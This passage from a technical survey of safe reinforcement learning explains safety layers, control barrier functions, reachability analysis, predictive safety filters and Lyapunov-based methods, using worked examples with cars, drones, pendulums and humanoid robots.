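With the safety layer, there were no violations in any of the ten runs on any task. The published counts come from a test episode after each training episode, so they do not directly measure violations during training. The layer also made learning much faster. On the spaceship tasks, DDPG learned a good policy only with the layer, because without it the ship kept crashing before it could reach the target and earn any reward.

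However, these counts exclude the data that the layer needed. For each task, Dalal and colleagues first ran 1,000 episodes of random actions, each ending when time ran out or the object broke a limit. The ball or spaceship could therefore have hit a wall hundreds of times before DDPG began training. A real car that collected its data this way would have many of its crashes before the layer began protecting it.

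Dalal and colleagues expect real operators to avoid this because many industrial systems already have stored logs or a cautious backup controller that takes over before anything breaks. But they also found that the layer needs data from varied actions. When they held one random action throughout each episode, the model's predictions became more accurate but the layer worked less well. Logs of careful driving may lack that variety. Where a reliable backup exists, it already prevents much of the harm, so the layer mainly reduces how often the backup has to step in.

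Later tests showed that the linear model suits some machines much better than others. *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark for safe learning, reports that the layer worked well on a simulated drone and a three-joint arm. On the four-legged Ant, whose movements are far from linear, the layer significantly increased violations. *Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models* (2022) reports that the layer failed to reduce violations in Safety Gym, and attributes this to the linear model and the lack of any bound on that model's errors.

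### Control barrier functions

Cheng and colleagues' method from 2019 does include an error bound, and it also limits how quickly a machine may approach danger. It uses a *control barrier function*, written h(s), which is positive when the machine is safe, zero at the edge of safety and negative beyond it. Each action must satisfy

h(next state) ≥ (1 − η) h(state)

where η is a number between 0 and 1. If h is 10 and η is 0.1, h must be at least 9 after the next step, at least 8.1 after the one after that, and so on. The machine can get ever closer to the edge but never cross it. With η = 1 the machine may go straight to the edge in one step, and with η = 0 it may not get any closer at all.

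A control barrier function h is valid only if it has the right sign and, in every state where h ≥ 0, some available action satisfies the condition. These states then form a *safe set*, where the machine obeys its limits and always has an action that keeps it inside. A *safety filter* checks each proposed action and changes any that would take the machine out of this set.

The filter has to predict the next state. Cheng and colleagues start with a rough physical model and add a correction:

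s′ = F(s) + G(s)a + d(s)

The engineers supply F and G, and d is everything their model leaves out, such as friction. A *Gaussian process*, a statistical method for estimating an unknown function, estimates d from data and calculates how uncertain each estimate is. It assumes that similar states are likely to have similar values of d, so its uncertainty is small near the measurements and large far from them. For a single state, the true value lies within two standard deviations of the estimate with a probability of about 95%.

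At each step, the filter looks for the smallest correction Δ to the policy's action. It has to

minimise ‖Δ‖ + Kε

subject to ĥ − kw ≥ (1 − η)h(s) − ε

Here ĥ is the predicted value of h after the corrected action, w is the standard deviation of that prediction, and k is the number of standard deviations the filter allows for. The corrected action must also stay within the motors' limits.

Suppose h must be at least 9 after the next step, the prediction for the proposed action is 9.2, and k is 2. If w is 0.15, the cautious estimate is 9.2 − 2 × 0.15 = 8.9, so the filter changes the action. If more data reduce w to 0.05, the estimate rises to 9.1 and the filter allows the same action. The filter therefore becomes less restrictive as it learns, but it can be very restrictive at first. Cheng, Zhao and Hovakimyan (2023) raise this objection to methods of this kind in *Safe and Efficient Reinforcement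 Learning using Disturbance-Observer-Based Control Barrier Functions*.

The term ε lets the filter choose the least bad action when no action satisfies the condition. K is so large (for example, 10¹²) that ε stays at zero whenever possible. Cheng and colleagues prove that if ε is always zero, the machine stays in the safe set with probability 1 − δ, where δ depends on k. If ε is sometimes positive but never exceeds ε_max, h can fall as low as −ε_max/η. With η = 0.1 and ε_max = 0.2, h could reach −2.

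The Gaussian process's 95% confidence applies to each state separately, so 95% confidence over a whole drive would require a larger k, which makes the filter more cautious.

### A pendulum and a line of cars

Cheng and colleagues first tested the filter on a simulated pendulum that had to stay within 1 radian (57 degrees) of upright. Their rough model overstated both the pendulum's mass and its length by 40%. DDPG and TRPO broke the limit severely while learning on their own, but never did with the filter. Under the first policy, the filter held the pendulum at the edge of the safe set. By the end of training, the policy balanced it upright and the filter had nothing to correct.

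The filter's success here is encouraging, but the theorem does not explain it. The effect of a given torque on the pendulum depends on its mass times the square of its length, so the rough model understated that effect by a factor of 1.4³, or about 2.7. The correction d(s) depends only on the state, so it cannot fully represent an error that grows with the torque.

In the second test, the program controlled the fourth of five simulated cars on a straight road. It had to save fuel in congested traffic and keep at least 2 metres from the cars in front and behind. It had a crude model of its own car, which ignored drag, and an inaccurate model of the neighbouring drivers. Almost all trials with DDPG or TRPO alone had collisions, even late in training, but there were none with the filter.

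DDPG never learned a good policy for this task, with or without the filter, but the car with the filter was still safe. This is a great advantage on a real road because DDPG so often fails by chance. With a working filter, a failed run wastes time and fuel but does not cause a crash.

### Which action to learn from

A filter complicates learning because the policy proposes one action and the machine carries out another. Suppose the policy proposes driving into an obstacle and the filter steers the car around it. If the program stores the proposed action with the good result, an ordinary critic learns that driving at obstacles is rewarding. The program should store the action the car carried out, since that action produced the result.

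Cheng and colleagues apply the same idea to the policy by training a second network to imitate the filter's past corrections and adding its output to the policy's action. The next update starts from the action the car took, instead of from an unsafe proposal that the filter has to correct again. Dalal and colleagues get a similar effect by treating the safety layer as the last layer of the actor.

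On-policy algorithms such as PPO are an exception to this rule. They must store the proposed action, because their updates depend on how likely the policy was to choose it (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024, *Safety Filtering While Training*). This works if the program treats the filter as part of the world, so that a command to steer at the obstacle has the effect of steering around it. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that a policy can learn this way without loss of final performance. Their proof requires a perfect filter, which intervenes only when an action would leave the largest possible safe set, and requires the same filter to stay in place after training.

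Storing the proposal has another drawback for DDPG. In the lane-keeping example, the layer turns commands of 0.6 and 0.9 into the same command, 0.4. A critic that learns from proposals would give both the same value, so its slope there would be zero and the actor would get no signal to steer less sharply. A common remedy is to subtract a penalty that grows with the size of the correction.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested such a penalty with PPO on a simulated drone, using a filter that plans many steps ahead. They also started each episode from a state that the filter could keep safe. These measures reduced the share of training steps in which the drone broke a limit from 82.8% to 0.22%. The remaining violations occurred because they had softened the limits slightly so that the filter could always find a solution. But the policy came to depend on the filter. When they removed it after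 training, the average score fell from 214 to 31 out of a possible 250.

### Removing the filter after training

Some engineers would still like to remove it. On a humanoid, sensor noise and limited computing power can make a filter hard to run. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, therefore use the filter only in simulation and train the policy to do without it. Their filter requires the velocity v to satisfy

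∇h·v ≥ −αh

This is the barrier condition for continuous time. The left side is the rate at which h changes, and α limits how fast h may fall. With one such condition, the nearest acceptable velocity has the same closed form as in Dalal and colleagues' layer, so the program can calculate it quickly in thousands of simulations at once. When the policy's proposed velocity would break the condition, the reward also includes a penalty that grows with the size of the correction.

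Yang and colleagues compared several versions on a simple simulated task, in which a point had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. The table gives success rates over 1,000 random layouts.

| Training | Success with filter after training | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Neither filter nor safety penalty | not tested | 51.4% |
| Safety penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
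| Filter and safety penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

A policy trained with the filter but no penalty did worse, once the filter was removed, than a policy trained without a filter. It had probably never learned to avoid obstacles, because the filter always did so. The penalty solved most of this problem, and the penalty alone did nearly as well as the penalty and filter together. The filter helped mainly by preventing violations during training, which are harmless in a simulator.

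The combined method also worked on a real humanoid, the Unitree G1. The robot walked around obstacles even when an operator commanded it to walk into them, and it climbed 30 cm steps on which an ordinary policy stumbled. It ran without a filter, so its safety was not guaranteed. On the simple task, removing the filter raised the policy's failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3% of layouts. *HULK* (2026), which uses the same training method for humanoids that push and pull heavy things, states that the unfiltered policy does not inherit the filter's guarantee.

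*FAITH* (2026) trains the policy through the filter, with no safety term in the reward, and keeps the filter in use afterward. This avoids the sudden loss of protection from removing the filter, but the filter is itself a learned network and can be wrong about states that were rare in its training.

### Adding a filter to a finished policy

Engineers can also add a filter only after training. *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that checks limits on joint position, speed and torque, and stops parts of the robot from hitting each other. Engineers can change the limits at any time without retraining. The filter takes about 0.35 milliseconds per step, well within the 2.5 milliseconds available on the team's humanoid.

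In a test on a real robot arm, a policy started from a posture it had not trained for. Without the filter, the arm exceeded a joint limit and triggered an emergency shutdown, but with the filter it stayed within the limit.

The humanoid, a Unitree H1, was a harder test. Its policy had been trained with a method that discourages violations, but on the real robot it still broke limits 10.04 times a second, mostly by commanding too much torque. The better of two versions of the filter reduced this to 0.80 times a second. It eliminated the torque violations, and the rest were excessive joint speeds, which had fallen only from 1.05 a second. In simulation, the filter removed every violation. The difference probably comes from errors in the model of the robot, whose official description was wrong about its mass by more than 8 kg.

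A humanoid can obey these limits and still fall. In simulated tests with aggressive speed commands, the unfiltered policy soon violated a joint or collision limit in every trial. With the filter it violated none, but every trial ended in a fall, after a median of about three seconds. A filter enforces only the limits that engineers give it, and "do not fall" is much harder to write as a function h than "do not bend this joint too far". On uneven ground the limits sometimes conflicted, so no action satisfied them all. The robot then had to damp its joints or use the original policy, and the guarantee no longer applied.

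### A car that cannot stop in time

The greatest weakness of a check one step ahead is that an action can be safe now and still make a later crash unavoidable. A car at speed v that brakes at b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. At 20 metres a second (72 km/h) with braking of 5 m/s², that is

20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues object that safety layers like Dalal and colleagues' are designed to prevent a violation at the next step, but don't ensure that the machine can stay safe afterwards. Suppose a fallen tree lies 59 metres ahead of the car, and the only limit is that the distance to it must not fall below zero. The car travels 2 metres in 0.1 seconds, so a check that covers only the next 0.1 seconds would allow it to continue at full speed for 29 steps. By then the tree is 1 metre away, and full braking would only slow the car to 19.7 metres a second before it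 hit.

Steering has the same problem. In 0.1 seconds, full steering moves the lane-keeping car only about 1 centimetre sideways, but it also turns the car towards the edge. If the signal in the earlier example had been the car's present position, the layer would have allowed full steering to the right. The projected position works better because it also depends on the car's heading. Muraccioli and colleagues handle joint limits similarly, making the permitted acceleration depend on both a joint's position and its speed.

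Dalal and colleagues address this with a safety margin. In the corridor, 1 unit wide, the layer started correcting the spaceship 0.05 units before each wall. The ship needed this margin because the linear model predicts no change when the engines are off, even if the ship is drifting towards a wall. A fixed margin is enough for a slow machine that can turn back within a few steps. A car would need a margin of 40 metres at 20 metres a second but only 2.5 metres at 5 metres a second, so a fixed margin that is safe on a main road would make it impossible to drive in town.

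A well-chosen h makes the margin depend on speed. If D is the distance to the tree, let

h = D − v²/(2b)

The value h is the distance that would be left over if the car braked fully from now on. At 60 metres from the tree and 20 metres a second, h is 20. With η = 0.1, the car may hold its speed for one step, which brings h to 18. At the next step h must be at least 16.2, but at constant speed it would be 16, so the filter brakes gently, at about 0.5 m/s². If h reaches zero, full braking keeps it at zero until the car stops just in front of the tree. Checking one step ahead is enough because h already accounts for the braking that would follow.

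A plausible but slightly different h can fail. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016), an early and influential paper, starts from the rule of thumb that the gap to the car ahead, in metres, should be at least 1.8 times the speed in metres a second, which gives h = D − 1.8v. At 20 metres a second, the rule allows a gap of 36 metres. That may be plenty behind a moving car, but it is 4 metres too short for a stationary obstacle, which the car would hit at about 6 metres a second. The paper then refines h to allow for limited braking. *Sufficient Conditions for Feasibility of Optimal Control Problems Using Control Barrier Functions* (2020) explains that if h doesn't allow for this limit, the barrier condition can require more braking than the car has, and then the filter's optimisation has no solution.

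Even the right formula works only with the right value of b. *Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems* (2020) notes that a car's maximum braking force is usually smaller on a rainy day. If the filter assumes 5 m/s² and the wet road allows only 3, the car needs 67 metres to stop instead of 40. If the filter starts full braking at 40 metres, the car will hit the tree at 12.6 metres a second. Data from dry roads would not reveal the error, so the car may have no evidence of it if it has never braked hard in the rain.

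Neither paper solves this part of the problem. Dalal and colleagues say that ensuring safety at every step may be intractable in general, and restrict themselves to machines that can correct a mistake within one or a few steps. Cheng and colleagues assume they already have a valid h. They call this a significant assumption and acknowledge that finding one is difficult and takes a lot of computation. For a car approaching a tree in a straight line, a one-line formula for stopping distance gives the safe set. No such formula exists for a humanoid losing its balance or a car sliding on a bend, so engineers have to compute the safe set or build it up from data.

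## Keeping a way back to safety when the model is uncertain

A filter can handle a wet road if the engineers know roughly how slippery it might be. Suppose they are sure that the car's maximum braking is between 3 and 5 m/s². At 20 m/s, a filter that assumes 3 m/s² starts full braking at least 67 metres from the fallen tree, so the car stops in time on any road within that range. On a dry road, where the car can brake at 5 m/s², this is 27 metres earlier than necessary. If the engineers then learn from data that the car can brake at 4 m/s² or better, the distance falls to 50 metres.

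Several methods extend this reasoning to machines with no simple formula for stopping. They permit an action only if a known backup, such as full braking, can bring the machine to safety afterwards under every model error the engineers consider possible. Because the backup is a program rather than a person taking over, engineers can calculate what it will do. The methods differ mainly in how they check that the backup will work.

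### Computing the safe set in advance

*Reachability analysis* calculates whether the machine can still avoid failure from each state. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) applied it to a four-rotor drone that learned to fly up and down in a room 2.8 metres high.

The method needs the limits (here the floor and the ceiling), the range of the motors, a model of the machine and a bound on the model's error. The drone's model was

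upward acceleration = ku + k₀ − 9.8 + d

Here u is the thrust command, between 0 and 1, and k and k₀ are constants the team measured with the drone on a scale. The last term, d, is everything the model leaves out. For the first experiment, they assumed d stayed within ±1.5 m/s².

The program then treats safety as a game. The controller chooses the thrust to keep the drone away from the floor and ceiling, and an imaginary opponent chooses d to make it crash. Let l(x) be the distance to the nearer of the two surfaces, and let V(x) be the smallest distance that will ever occur if both sides play perfectly from state x. In steps of time,

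V(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of min over d of V(x′) }

where x′ is the next state. The program starts with V = l at every point on a grid of states and applies this rule repeatedly until the values stop changing. Suppose the drone is half a metre up and falling fast. If even full thrust leads to a state with V = −0.1, then V is −0.1 now as well, and the opponent can force a crash although the drone is still in the air.

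States with V ≥ 0 form the safe set. The learning policy can take any action while V is above zero. When V reaches zero, a safety controller takes over and applies the action that raises V fastest against the worst possible d.

The error bound determines how early this happens. Suppose the model predicts that full thrust gives a net upward acceleration of 5 m/s². If that prediction can be off by up to 1.5 m/s², the guaranteed acceleration is only 3.5 m/s². A drone falling at 2 m/s then needs 2²/(2 × 3.5) = 0.57 m to stop, instead of 0.40 m.

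If d stays within its bound, the drone never hits the floor or ceiling, whatever the learning algorithm does. Fisac and colleagues also proved that the drone stays safe even if the bound holds only in the states where V equals some fixed number between zero and its current value, because the safety controller can then stop V from falling below that number.

The computation becomes impossible for machines with many state variables. The drone's state had only two, height and vertical speed, because a separate onboard controller kept it level. With 50 grid points per variable, two variables need 2,500 points and six need about 16 billion. A drone that can move and rotate freely has 12 variables and would need more than 10²⁰ points. Oh and colleagues put the practical limit of exact methods at about six variables. Fisac and colleagues note that some larger systems can be split into parts that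 a computer can solve separately.

Speed is another obstacle, since each new error bound requires a new calculation. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) presents a solver that runs this calculation on the robot in real time, using a graphics processor.

### A drone that learned from free fall

In their first experiment, Fisac and colleagues started the drone in mid-air with all the policy's weights set to zero, so the policy let it fall. Near the floor, the safety controller applied full thrust and the drone hovered just above the ground. For a while the policy kept briefly regaining control and losing it. After about 40 seconds it got the drone to climb, and after 60 seconds the drone roughly followed its target, which alternated between heights of 1.5 and 0.1 metres. The drone never crashed, and by this point the safety controller stepped in only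 during fast descents.

This is strong evidence that a filter can protect a real machine even when its first policy is useless. But the test conditions were favourable, because an external motion-capture system measured the drone's position and the room contained no moving obstacles.

The second experiment let the drone revise its error bound from flight data. A Gaussian process estimated d at each state, and the program used the 95% confidence interval as the new bound. After ten seconds of flight, the program spent about two seconds computing a new safe set. That set was too large because it was based on too little data.

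A second check prevented an accident. During flight, the program kept estimating the probability that d was within its bound at the drone's current state. When this probability fell too low, the safety controller took over, even if V was still positive. This happened several times and kept the drone away from the ground. Once the program had 20 seconds of data, it computed a better safe set, and the check caused no more interventions.

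The third experiment tested a disturbance that the model did not include. A lighter drone flew with an assumed error of up to 2 m/s², and then the team switched on a fan near the floor. With the extra check, the drone detected the mismatch and stayed out of the moving air. Without it, the drone hit the ground repeatedly even though the reachability filter was still running, because the filter's guarantee relied on an error bound that was wrong.

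The extra check does not fully restore the guarantee, because it tests the bound only at the drone's present state, while the proof requires the bound to hold along a whole boundary. Fisac and colleagues describe a version that checks the boundary, but the necessary probabilities are hard to compute for more than about 25 sample points. The local check also helps only if it detects the error early enough for the system to respond. The fan's effect grew gradually as the drone descended, but a car that drives onto black ice may lose the grip it needs to stop before the check detects that the bound is wrong.

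### Planning a way back at every step

A *predictive safety filter* looks for one safe route from the machine's current state instead of computing the safe set for every state. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) describes a version that works with an uncertain model.

The filter needs a model with an estimate of its error, the machine's limits, and a small *terminal set* of states where a known controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely. For a car, this might be standing still in a safe place. At every step, the filter plans N actions ahead. It has to

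minimise ‖u₀ − u_policy‖

subject to:

- the model's predictions for each step of the plan
- every planned state and action staying within the limits, with a safety margin
- the model being accurate enough along the whole route
- the last planned state lying in the terminal set

Here u₀ is the first planned action and u_policy is the action the learning policy proposes. If a safe route can start with the proposed action, the filter leaves the action unchanged. Otherwise, the filter makes the smallest change to it that allows a safe route.

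The machine takes only the first action, then the filter plans again. If the filter can't find a new route, it reuses the previous one, which still has N − 1 steps left, and adjusts it for any deviation. If planning keeps failing, the machine follows that route until it reaches the terminal set, where the backup controller takes over.

Model errors accumulate along a route, so the margin has to grow with each step. At step i, the filter reduces every limit by the fraction

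εᵢ = ε(1 − ρ^(i/2)) / (1 − √ρ)

The number ρ describes how quickly a controller can pull the machine back towards its planned route, and ε sets the size of the margin. Wabersich and Zeilinger used ρ = 0.99 and ε = 0.02 in their experiment. With these values, the limits are 2% tighter after one step, about 20% tighter after 10 and 38% tighter after 20.

The machine provably stays within its limits at all times with at least a chosen probability, provided that the filter can find a route at the start, the machine can correct small deviations from a route, and the error estimate is right at every step with that same probability.

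The test used a simulated pendulum that had to swing from hanging (0 degrees) to upright (180 degrees) without passing 185 degrees. The terminal set was slow movement within 30 degrees of hanging, with the motor off. The pendulum could therefore swing up only while it still had a way to come back down on the allowed side. It learned the task in eight episodes, or 30 seconds of simulated time, without breaking a limit. The filter made fewer corrections as the model improved. Without the filter, the same learning policy broke the limits.

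One weakness of the method is that it plans only a short time ahead. At ten steps a second, a 20-step plan covers two seconds. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² can slow by only 10 m/s in that time, so a filter that requires every plan to end at a standstill would limit the car to 36 km/h. Driving at 72 km/h would need at least 40 steps, and the computer has to finish each plan before the next action is due.

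The filter can also fail when the model is only slightly wrong. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that minor deviations can leave the original filter without a solution and put the machine at risk. They add a second planning problem that allows temporary violations but penalizes them. This problem always has a solution, and it steers the machine back to states where the original filter works, though the machine may already have broken a limit by then.

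Some uses of the idea don't meet all the theory's conditions. Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning*, trained DDPG to help a simulated car drift around bends. DDPG chose how sharply the car should turn and estimated the road's friction, and the filter corrected the turn to keep the car on the track. But the filter's plan didn't have to end in a known safe state, so the car could begin a slide that was safe for the length of the plan but couldn't be ended safely.

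### Enlarging the safe set with a Lyapunov function

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) defines safety as always being able to return to a goal state, such as driving at a reasonable speed in the middle of the lane. Its method updates both the policy and the safe set.

The main tool is a *Lyapunov function*, v(x), which is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. If the policy lowers v at every step, the machine has to approach the goal, just as a ball that keeps losing height in a bowl ends up at the bottom. If v falls at every step from all states where v is at most c, a machine that starts in one of those states can never leave them, because leaving would require v to rise above c. These states therefore form a safe set, which grows as c increases.

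With an uncertain model, the program can't know exactly how far v will fall. It uses a Gaussian process to predict the next state, μ, and the uncertainty of that prediction, σ. It then requires

v(μ) + Lβσ < v(x) − Kτ

The constant L limits how quickly v can change between nearby states, and β sets how cautious the program is. The program checks this condition only at points on a grid, so the term Kτ adds a margin for the states in between, with a larger margin for a coarser grid.

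Suppose v is 5 now and the model predicts 4.6. With L = 2, β = 2 and σ = 0.05, the cautious estimate is 4.8. If the grid margin is 0.1, the limit is 4.9 and the state passes. With σ = 0.1, the cautious estimate would be 5.0 and the state would fail until the program had more data.

Learning repeats these steps:

1. Improve the policy under the current model.
2. Find the largest c for which every grid point with v ≤ c passes the test.
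3. Among the actions that certainly keep the machine inside this set, choose the one whose result is most uncertain.
4. Try that action, then use the current policy as the backup that brings the machine back.
5. Add the result to the data and start again.

Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the machine never leaves the true safe set while it learns. An idealised version of their method also eventually explores nearly everything the given Lyapunov function allows.

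They tested the practical version on a simulated pendulum that had to stay upright, with a motor too weak to bring it back up beyond a certain angle. The first model underestimated the pendulum's mass and ignored friction, so the first policy was safe only in a small region. After 50 measurements, the safe region was much larger, the policy balanced the pendulum far better, and the pendulum had never fallen.

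The theorem does not fully cover this result. The theoretical value of β was very cautious, so Berkenkamp and colleagues set it to 2 to learn faster. The confidence then applies to each state separately rather than to all of them together.

The method also requires engineers to supply a first policy that is already safe near the goal, a suitable Lyapunov function, and limits on how quickly the machine's behaviour can change from one state to the next. For mechanical systems, total energy is often a good Lyapunov function, and the experiment used the expected future cost. But a robot's motion changes abruptly when its foot or hand hits something, which breaks the assumption of smooth behaviour. The grid also grows with the number of state variables, as in reachability analysis, although the current policy remains safe however long the next update takes.

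### A ground vehicle refined under a filter

By 2026, filters of this kind were protecting larger machines. In *Beyond Safe Execution*, Li and colleagues combined a control barrier function with a predictive plan to protect a ground vehicle while it learned. The policy proposes a point to drive to, and the filter simulates how a model predictive controller would drive there. At each predicted step, the barrier value h must be at least a fraction ρ of its value at the previous step. The plan must also end in a set of states from which a backup controller can keep the vehicle safe. If the proposed point fails either test, the filter searches for another that passes both.

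A person first drove the vehicle past an obstacle 24 times, 12 on each side, and the policy learned to imitate these drives. It then practised two harder tasks with the filter on. In one, something blocked one of the demonstrated routes, and in the other, the vehicle had to drive a figure of eight around two obstacles. After training, Li and colleagues froze the policy and also tested it on a 90-degree bend with two obstacles, which it had never practised.

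The table compares the method with the controller working alone, the original imitation policy, and a version of SAC whose critic predicts the spread of returns. A run succeeds if the vehicle arrives without colliding, leaving the road or breaking another safety rule. The learned policies were tested with the filter's corrections off, except in the last column, which comes from separate tests with the filter on.

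| Method | Blocked route | Figure of eight | New bend | Corrected steps, blocked route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller alone | 100% | 95% | 85% | none |
| Imitation only | 85% | 65% | 55% | 4.31% |
| SAC variant | 95% | 90% | 90% | 2.46% |
| Li and colleagues' method | 100% | 100% | 95% | 0.68% |

At ten decisions a second, the filter corrected the imitation policy about once every 2.3 seconds and the final policy about once every 15 seconds. The vehicle learned to drive well with little help, but each success rate comes from only 20 drives, so even a perfect score is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14%.

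These results provide less evidence about safety during learning, because Li and colleagues do not report how many violations occurred while the real vehicle was training. In simulation, their method had an average safety cost of 0.18 over a million training steps, so the filter prevented nearly all violations.

Their theorem shows how small breaches of the barrier condition can add up to such violations, as they can with Cheng and colleagues' filter. If ρ is 0.9 and the real vehicle falls 2 centimetres short of the condition at every step, it can end up 20 centimetres too close to an obstacle. The theorem also assumes that the filter can always find a solution, and it doesn't cover the time between the filter's checks.

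The controller working alone failed in three of its 20 drives around the new bend, and in at least one of them it hit the second obstacle. The filter could fail too, because it relies on the same kind of model and plan.

Perception is another source of error. The theorems behind all these filters assume that the machine's state and the limits are known, but the ground vehicle had to estimate them from laser scanners, cameras, radar and a navigation system. If a camera places a pedestrian two metres too far away, the car will stop two metres too late even if the braking calculation is perfect. Engineers can add a margin for ordinary measurement errors, but no reasonable margin helps if the sensors miss the pedestrian.

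### Do filters make learning slow or timid?

Filters can slow learning. When the safety controller was flying Fisac and colleagues' drone, the policy learned little about the effects of its own commands. Its learning algorithm was on-policy, so it could make little use of data from the controller's actions.

Off-policy algorithms have a related problem, because the actor learns little from proposed actions that the filter replaces. Cao and colleagues add that sudden switches between the policy and the backup make the critic's estimates less reliable.

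In an extreme case from Li and colleagues' simulated tests, a policy that learned from the critic alone got worse during online training, and the filter had to correct 37% of its steps, compared with 3% for the imitation policy. Their own method avoided this partly by training the policy to copy the filter's corrections and partly by training a network to predict interventions so that the policy could avoid them early. When the policy did not learn from the corrections, the filter's intervention rate rose from 0.72% to 4.98%.

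Cao and colleagues soften the intervention instead. Their method blends the policy's action with a safe one:

executed action = (1 − λ) × policy's action + λ × safe action

The weight λ rises from 0 to 1 as danger increases. Let m be the average safety margin of the policy's actions in the current state, s the spread of that margin, and M the margin of the safe action. The smallest sufficient weight is approximately

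λ = (βs − m) / (M − m + βs)

where β sets the acceptable risk. With m = 0.1, s = 0.1, M = 0.4 and β = 2, λ is 0.2. The machine then follows the policy for 80% of the action, and the random exploration also shrinks by 20%. The actor keeps learning because its output still affects what the machine does.

This smoothness weakens the protection. The formula assumes the margin changes linearly between the two actions. With β = 2 and normally distributed margins, about 2% of the actions in that state would still be unsafe, so the method needs a hard override as a last resort if the limit must never be violated.

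A filter need not permanently prevent the machine from learning the best behaviour. Oh and colleagues explain why with a theorem about perfect filters, which step in only when an action could leave the largest possible safe set.

A policy that never proposes an unsafe action behaves the same with and without the filter, so every safe policy is still available to the learner. Any other policy becomes safe once its actions pass through the filter. The best return with the filter is therefore the best return that any safe policy can achieve. If learning gets within ε of the best return with the filter on, the machine is also within ε of the best safe return.

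The theorem needs several assumptions:

- Every episode starts in the safe set.
- Rewards have an upper and a lower limit.
- The machine's behaviour and the filter do not change over time.
- A perfect filter exists.

Its guarantee of success also applies only to learning algorithms that would succeed without a filter, which DDPG may not, and doesn't cover how long learning takes.

The requirement that the filter is perfect matters most when the model is uncertain. Suppose a car could safely pass 20 centimetres from a wall, but a cautious error bound makes the filter keep it a metre away. If the only route has half a metre of clearance, the car will never learn to use it. Better data can enlarge the safe set, but this changes the filter, and the theorem applies only once the filter has stopped changing. Some machines may have no perfect filter. If gusts can in principle have any strength,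 no action is certain to keep a drone in the safe set.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea with SAC on a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium. In one task the car had to reach a goal without hitting four pillars or the surrounding wall, and in the other it had to drive fast around a circle inside a wall. They used two filters. The first simulated each proposed action, followed by a learned backup policy, and allowed the action only if the car could then stop. The second used a neural network to estimate whether the state was safe.

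The first filter allowed no violations in five runs of each task, with each run lasting 100,000 or 150,000 steps. The second allowed some, but fewer than ordinary SAC or CPO. The final policies trained with either filter did at least as well as those trained without one. On the circle task, the first filter also made learning considerably faster, because the car spent less time on actions that would have ended at the wall.

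The objection that filtering makes a machine too timid therefore applies only to overcautious filters. The tests were much easier than real conditions, because the first filter could predict the result of each action in simulation, while on a real car it would depend on an imperfect model. That filter also relied on the machine being able to stop safely, which a small car can do in an empty arena but a drone in the air cannot.

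### Learning the filter or the model

The second filter uses a neural network to get around the limit of six state variables. Safety Gymnasium gives the car more than 40 measurements, far too many for a grid, so Oh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the network to estimate the same kind of safety value that reachability analysis computes exactly. The violations in their tests came from errors in these estimates. Like other failure predictors, the network has to be trained on examples of failure, which here came from a simulator.

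Simulating each proposal with the backup policy makes a learned filter much more dependable. A poor backup then makes the filter more cautious, because fewer proposals lead to a safe stop, but it doesn't make the filter approve a crash as long as the simulation is right. The guarantee depends on the model and the stopping state, not on the network's accuracy.

Vignola and colleagues learn the model itself. They assume a Gaussian process can describe the machine, and they draw many complete models from that process, each consistent with the data. Their program then looks for a policy whose expected cost stays within a tightened limit in every one of these models. If at least one sampled model is very close to the real machine, the policy will meet the limit on the real machine too.

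The program also requires each new policy to visit states where the models are uncertain enough for new data to be informative. Data from each episode rule out some models, so the policy can gradually become less cautious.

Proving that one of the samples is close enough can take an enormous number of them. To be sure with probability 1 − δ, the program needs

M ≥ log δ / log(1 − exp(−n(B²/2 + φ)))

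models. Here n is the number of state variables, B limits how large and irregular the first model's error can be, and φ grows as the required accuracy becomes stricter. With n = 4, B = 2, φ = 1 and δ = 0.05, M is about 490,000. With eight state variables, it is about 80 billion. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the number can be large, and found that far fewer models were enough to obtain safe policies in practice. But a program that uses fewer loses the proof.

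The method also needs a first policy that meets the cost limit in every model the engineers consider possible. They might get one from a simulator or recorded data. They also have to choose B, which must cover the difference between that simulator and the real machine. If they set B too high, there may be no policy that qualifies to start learning with, but if they set it too low, the models may not include the real machine.

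For more complex machines, Vignola and colleagues replace the Gaussian process with an *ensemble*, a group of neural networks trained to predict the next state. The policy must meet the limit under every network's predictions. This method handles many more state variables, but the theorem doesn't cover it. Networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake about a wet road if that data includes no wet roads.
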